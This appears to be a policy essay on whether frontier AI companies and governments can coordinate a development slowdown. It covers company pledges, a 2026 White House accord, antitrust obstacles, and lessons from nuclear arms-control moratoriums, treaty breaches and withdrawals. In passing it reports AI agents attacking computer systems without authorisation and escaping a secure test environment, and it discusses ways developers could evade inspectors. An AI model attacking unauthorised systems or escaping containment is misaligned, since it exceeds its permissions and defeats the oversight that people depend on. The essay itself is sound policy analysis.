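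These models fit a large industry better than the AI frontier, where only a few companies compete and may have few chances to copy what worked. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) also notes that this research has mostly treated development as either safe or unsafe, whereas companies negotiating a slowdown would argue about degrees of safety.

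### What the companies promised in autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents.
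- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, but he did not set a speed.

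Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz recounts, but none of them named a limit. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

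On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

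The accord does not limit training, compute or the pace of research. A company could double its speed and still comply, as long as its controls worked as intended. The text quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) makes every company responsible for developing "its own technology safely", so no company's promise depends on what the others do. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

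| Text | What it commits companies to | Limit on speed | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | None | None |
| Rivals' endorsements | OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators | None | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies will adopt four layers of control | None | None |
| Amodei's November essay | Anthropic will try several temporary measures | A 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks, for Anthropic only | None |

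### What they have done since

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's November essay. Parekh summarises the other measures it announced. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into more capable ones, but can use it for safety work. The company has postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, having already moved dozens. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better filter out misuse.

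Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise. They still go further than anything in the September texts. Anthropic has now partly met a challenge from David Sacks, who dared it and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

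The 14-day wait is short. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one. Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait, so they lose only seven days of progress. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, in which case they would lose 30 to 45 days. A fixed wait matters more as AI development speeds up, because it limits how many generations of models can help build their successors in a year. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 such generations and a 90-day wait at most four. A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, depending on what counts as an advance.

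It is less clear whether the other companies are slowing down. OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, but it did so because its agents had escaped a secure test environment. On the day its president signed the accord, it also launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced delays like Anthropic's. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. So far, Anthropic appears to be slowing down alone, and its rivals can either match its restraint or exploit it.

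### Why an agreed pause might be illegal

AI companies that wanted to agree on a slowdown would face a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition (the "rule of reason"). But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that they consider no justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could see a coordinated pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

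Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and lawsuits by individual states.

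The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself, the risk is low, because a violation requires an agreement. If they formally agree to stop together, the risk is high. They could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, which would test their models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The terms that would make a pause stable, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defection, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. The peer sanctions in the evolutionary models would carry the same legal risk.

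Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may also deter companies from cooperating in ways other than pauses, such as testing models together or sharing safety information.

Six days after the September endorsements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

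The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Courts can infer one from companies' behaviour, but the public endorsements set no pace, start date or penalty, and look more like a shared opinion. This vagueness may help the companies in court, but without more precise terms, none of them can hold the others to a slowdown.

### Exemption, guidance or mandate

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Altman is right about work that each company can do alone, including giving evaluators access, but a joint limit on speed is much riskier without legal protection.

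The weakest form of protection is official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that the agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. They could also sue if companies had a waiver that only ruled out action by federal agencies.

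Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that lets companies negotiate a slowdown openly, but the exemption would not make anyone join or comply. Companies could also use it as cover for ordinary collusion, for instance by discussing prices or dividing up customers at safety meetings. Felstead therefore opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions.

If a law required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, companies would not need to agree with each other, and obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. The subscribers suing the companies say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption. A mandate would also cover reluctant companies and could carry penalties large enough to deter cheating. Its main limits are that Congress might choose a bad threshold and that a national law would leave Chinese developers free to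 catch up.

Felstead called a mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that members of the incoming Congress want to regulate AI more heavily, but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

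### Whether common rules protect the leaders

Critics from different political camps suspect that the leading companies want rules that would entrench them. Sacks, who supports faster development, raised this possibility. Karpf (2026), who wants tougher government regulation, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to business, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

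Supporters of a common rule reply that it removes the penalty for caution. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company $1 billion in postponed sales and another $3 billion because customers switch to a rival. If every company has to wait, customers have less reason to switch, and the cost falls to about $1 billion. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, and none could be confident that the others would.

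Both arguments can be true of the same rule. If audits cost $100 million a year, they take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for a newcomer that earns $1 billion. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms but not a newcomer about to challenge the leaders. A freeze would also protect the leaders by fixing everyone's position. But a waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would mostly slow whoever was ahead, so it would do little to entrench the leaders. Examining whom each rule would burden is therefore more useful than guessing at its sponsor's motives.

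Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, evaluators could come to depend on the company they were checking, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did with Enron. If they earned a fifth as much as the company's engineers, many would end up applying for jobs there.

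Amodei's November proposals partly address this. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and to let government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. But the evaluators could still depend on the company unless the law also settled who paid them. A levy on all frontier developers could fund them, and a ban on joining a company soon after inspecting it would make them less likely to be lenient in the hope of a job there.

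## Cheating and withdrawal in past arms treaties

The closest precedent for an unverified mutual pause is the halt in nuclear testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from November 1958 to September 1961. Other arms agreements offer more evidence about secret cheating and what happens when a country openly leaves.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), and the fallout alarmed people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions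 down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same.

Nobody built the posts, so each side had to rely on its own instruments. Both sides rushed to finish their tests. The United States carried out 13 in the last seven days before the moratorium, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, and the Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would refrain from testing "for the time being". If the United States had followed a grim trigger strategy, which permanently ends cooperation after one violation, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

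The commitments soon weakened further. In December 1959, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) declared that the United States would be free to test from the new year but would announce any tests first. The Soviet Union had promised to refrain from testing only as long as the Western powers did. France, an American ally that had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet negotiator warned that French tests might force his country to resume testing.

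Meanwhile, the talks on a permanent ban had stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later for 12, while the Soviet Union offered three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position", the same weakness he was hiding during the missile gap. Inspections to verify the ban would also have exposed that weakness, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

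Air Force analysts made the dispute worse by greatly overestimating the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and therefore how many inspections were needed. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error. American officials also disagreed about how good monitoring had to be. Secretary of State Christian Herter would have accepted an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, while conservative senators wanted an ironclad one. Critics worked out how a country might muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavern, which would have needed to be about a million cubic metres for a ten-kiloton bomb.

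By 1961 the American and Soviet governments were both under pressure to resume nuclear testing. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to restart if there was no agreement after 60 days of talks (Ogle, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, 1985), and in July a poll found that Americans favoured resuming by more than two to one. Kennedy held off, mainly because he feared the reaction abroad. American intelligence analysts thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. In the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), they judged that the Soviet decision probably came in late July, during a crisis over Berlin, after many months of preparation at the test sites.

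On 30 August, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. American acoustic sensors picked it up almost immediately. The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever. The moratorium collapsed even though detection of the tests worked very well. The Soviet advantage came from preparing for the tests, which the moratorium did not forbid.

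The United States responded on 15 September 1961 with an underground test that yielded only 2.6 kilotons. Kennedy had wanted a test larger than the first Soviet one, which analysts initially put at about 150 kilotons. The Americans had dismantled most of their test facilities and did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

In his 1962 broadcast address, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected pausing tests while staying ready to resume them. He said top scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay on standby waiting for another country to break an agreement. AI companies might find it easier to stay ready, because their chips and engineers would have other work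 to do during a pause.

The late response was not disastrous. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not produced nuclear superiority, and American and British experts thought the Soviet Union would need two or three years to gain an overall advantage if the United States did not test in the atmosphere. The Americans therefore responded well within the time they had. In Gan's example, however, a delay of eight months would use up two-thirds of the initial response window.

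The Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in 1961 looks more like withdrawal after secret preparation, although Kennedy accused it of breaking the moratorium. The Soviet Union announced its tests in advance, and neither side was under a firm obligation by then. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 shows none between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961. If the list is complete, neither superpower secretly conducted a full-scale test in almost 34 months, although inspectors could not have stopped them.

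The United States and the Soviet Union may both have used a grey area, however. American scientists carried out hydronuclear tests, which start a nuclear chain reaction but typically release no more energy than a few pounds of TNT. *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) finds that at least one test appears to have helped develop a tactical warhead. The Soviet Union did similar work, but the dates are not public. Under an AI pause, developers could likewise keep learning from experiments too small to count as training runs.

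In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. They left underground testing legal, so they no longer had to agree on inspectors. Both superpowers stopped atmospheric tests for good but made underground ones routine, and the arms race continued. An AI treaty that limited only large training runs could have a similar result if developers shifted their efforts to post-training and small experiments. The United States promised to stay ready to resume the banned tests, despite Kennedy's doubts about standby laboratories. China and France refused to sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

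### Secret breaches

| Case | What the agreement banned | Checks in place | Time from breach to discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1975 | Making or keeping biological weapons | None | 4 years to strong suspicion, 14 to an insider's account | Private pressure, then visits to some sites |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, late 1970s | Early-warning radars deep inside a country | Satellites | A few years | The US held up a new treaty until the Soviets agreed to dismantle it |
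| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1980s | Building nuclear weapons | Inspections of declared sites | About 10 years | UN inspectors dismantled it after Iraq lost a war |
| Russia's 9M729 missile, from 2008 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and spying | About 5 years until the US raised it with Russia | The US left the treaty in 2019 |

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected that the anthrax came from a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain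 in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

This case is discouraging for anyone relying on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. If there were 30,000, and it took 14 years for one to give foreign governments a full account, each person's implied chance of doing so was about 0.00024% a year. That is about one two-thousandth of the 0.5% used earlier to illustrate how quickly people might expose a secret AI project. Many of the workers probably knew only about their own part, and a single case can't establish a rate, but it shows that a police state can keep a large secret for many years.

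The Krasnoyarsk radar was easier to find because it was enormous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, before it was finished. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach in 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to complete a new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar stood. This pressure took six years to work, and it worked because the Soviet Union wanted the new agreement.

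Iraq cheated while inspectors were visiting regularly. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began trying to enrich uranium in buildings that inspectors did not enter. The IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found none missing. The agency later gained wider inspection powers, but only in states that accept them. In an AI agreement, even perfect monitoring of declared chips would miss undeclared ones.

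Russia seems to have used permitted tests to hide its development of a banned missile. According to American officials, it tested the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed, and at shorter range from a mobile one. Together the tests showed that the missile could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Russia denies the breach. The United States complained privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but did not leave the treaty until 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile. The case shows the difficulty of responding to a suspected violation, which Iklé raised with his question "After detection—what?", more than the difficulty of monitoring.

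### Open exits

| Exit | Notice | What the departing country had prepared | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaties, 1934–36 | 2 years | Designs for giant battleships | Built more and larger ships |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | 1 day, by its own count | A reactor and a store of spent fuel containing plutonium | Held talks, then imposed sanctions after a nuclear test |
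| United States, ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | 6 months | Plans for missile defences in Alaska | Russia abandoned another arms treaty |
| United States, Iran nuclear deal, 2018 | None | Sanctions ready to return in stages | Iran kept to the limits for a year, then exceeded them in steps |

The naval treaties allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Many Japanese officers resented this, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw. While the limits still applied, its designers worked on the Yamato class, ships nearly twice the legal size of 35,000 tons. Japan began building the first in November 1937 and kept its true size secret. The other navies knew the limits were ending and had time to start building, but they did not know how large the new Japanese ships would be.

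In March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it was hiding plutonium, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice with one day to go, then revived it in January 2003 and claimed to be out the next day. An AI agreement could close this loophole by restarting the notice period whenever a country revives a suspended withdrawal. But a longer notice period might not have helped, because other governments had almost four years before North Korea's first bomb test in October 2006 and could not agree on a response that would prevent it.

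The American exits show that a lawful withdrawal can also do harm. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia quickly abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia otherwise reacted calmly, because it had more than enough missiles to overwhelm the planned defences. In 2018, though, Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

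The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main nuclear commitments when a new US president withdrew the United States from the Iran deal because he considered its terms too weak. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%. Inspectors can reassure a country that its rival is complying now, but they cannot predict whether the rival's next government will stay in the agreement.

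### Treaties that held, and the end of New START

The INF Treaty worked well for years before Russia broke it. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, while the other side's inspectors watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. The 1991 START treaty added hundreds of inspections and cuts in long-range weapons.

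Its successor, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads from 2018. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. Both countries met the limits on time. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In 2023 it suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. American officials thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly in 2024, though they could no longer check in person.

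New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The two countries reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). By late September there were still no negotiations, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

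The United States and Russia have no treaty limiting their nuclear forces, though public statements have since become friendlier. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty covering all nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Later that week Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

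Under both the INF Treaty and New START, inspections ended years before the limits did. Russia began testing a banned missile seven years after INF inspections stopped, and New START's limits lasted almost six years without inspections. The lack of inspections may not have caused the INF breach, since Russia also had new reasons to want such missiles. But an AI agreement would probably fail much faster once inspections lapsed, because the time available to respond to a violation could shrink within months.

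### What high compliance proves

There seems to be no reliable count of breaches across all arms treaties. The best figures are for the nuclear safeguards run by the IAEA, whose board has formally found six states in breach: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 185 members without nuclear weapons, so roughly 97% of them have never been formally found in breach.

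Most of those countries would not have built a bomb even without the treaty. Suppose that only ten members ever seriously wanted one and five of them cheated. Compliance would still be about 97% overall, but only 50% among the countries the treaty had to restrain.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who thought enforcement matters little because states mostly obey their treaties, and usually break them through confusion or lack of means. Downs and his colleagues measured a treaty's depth by how far it moved states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

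Many treaties bring together countries for which T is barely above C, or even below it. Under an AI slowdown, leading developers would have to give up something they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get. A 97% compliance rate among countries with no such temptation is almost no evidence of how those developers would behave.

Treaties can still be useful despite selection. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for it in a 2016 statistical study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found even so that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They had to estimate what each country would have wanted without the treaty, which nobody can observe directly. The INF eliminations were deep cuts in working weapons, but it is similarly hard to know how much the treaty caused them, because Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations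 with the West.

Undiscovered breaches count as compliance in the historical record, which makes treaties look better than they are. But the record also leaves out cases where a treaty worked because a government considered cheating and decided that inspectors would catch it. The famous cases are mostly ones where something went badly wrong, so they probably exaggerate how long the typical breach stays hidden.

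### Whether a rival's record predicts its conduct on AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat while American law forces the United States to comply. They point to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet and Russian record on arms control, and China's conduct under trade agreements. They recommend that the United States move as fast as possible while denying China chips and other inputs.

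Only the last part of this evidence concerns China, and it is about trade. China has never accepted a negotiated limit on its nuclear forces, so it has no record of keeping or breaking one. The United States has accused it of secret low-yield nuclear tests and questioned its compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. China denies both charges. These accusations are a reason for caution, but there is much less evidence of Chinese violations than of Soviet ones.

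Between 1988 and 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors, as the INF Treaty required, while the same leaders broke the Biological Weapons Convention by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Only the INF Treaty provided for inspections, though Soviet leaders may also have cared less about the missiles. A country's incentives and its chance of being caught seem to matter at least as much as its character.

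A rival's record of cheating is still useful for judging new evidence. In the earlier example, a country had a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and an alarm from a fairly weak monitoring system was correct only 25% of the time. If the rival's history raised that 5% chance to 30%, the same alarm would be correct 73% of the time, just below the 79% certainty at which restarting makes sense at the baseline payoffs. Distrust can therefore justify a faster investigation or more inspectors without ruling out an agreement.

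Chinese leaders can also study the American record. Dodge and Hochberg say American institutions prevent cheating while an agreement is in force, and it is probably harder to hide a large illegal programme from Congress and the press. But American presidents left the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal without a vote in Congress. So the United States may worry more about secret Chinese work, while China worries that the next American president will withdraw. Inspections would address only the American worry. China might also want a long notice period for withdrawal, or a third country to hold compensation that the United States would forfeit by leaving.

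### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Nuclear explosions are among the easiest human activities to detect, and missile silos are visible from space, but biological weapons need only ordinary-looking laboratories. AI falls between the two because inspectors can see a large data centre but not what it is computing. AI depends on scarce chips, as nuclear weapons depend on rare materials, and this helps inspectors. Software is harder to track. New START gave every missile its own identifying number, but a developer can copy an AI model in minutes and show inspectors a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests on secure hardware that can prove the model's code and weights match those in use, though they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined government.

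AI is harder to control than most earlier weapons because it can be developed faster. Japan took four years to finish its first giant battleship, and North Korea took almost four years to test a bomb after leaving its treaty. Such slow programmes gave other countries time to make mistakes. At the baseline, deterring cheating requires a 32% chance of detecting a breach within Gan's 12-month window. If inspectors took four years on average to discover a breach, the chance would be only 22%, and if they took ten years, it would be under 10%. Monitoring as slow as in the four secret breaches would therefore be too weak, unless a secret AI project needed several years to become decisive, as Plan A assumes.

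AI also has far more civilian value than missiles or nuclear tests. Dodge and Hochberg note that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could count. Limits would therefore sacrifice more civilian benefits, and cheating would be easier to disguise as civilian use. But a treaty could also encourage compliance by letting members keep using AI in medicine and industry, and cutting off their access to chips if they cheated. Missile treaties could not offer a similar incentive, because nuclear missiles have no harmless uses. Dodge and Hochberg also say that the inputs to AI are not suited to inspections or ceilings, yet their own plan depends on controlling chips, so smuggling would weaken both their plan and a treaty.

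The most important difference may be how much military advantage cheating could bring. None of the secret breaches described here gave the side that cheated a decisive advantage. The superpowers had so many nuclear weapons that one illegal radar or missile could not remove the other side's ability to retaliate, so the United States could spend years arguing about a violation. Governments may even have accepted those limits because cheating could not be decisive. If a secret AI project could give a decisive advantage, these treaties are a poor guide to how governments would behave, and six years would be far too long to wait for a rival to dismantle it. If rivals could copy or defend against an advance within a few months, AI would be more like the earlier weapons, and an agreement could survive some cheating.
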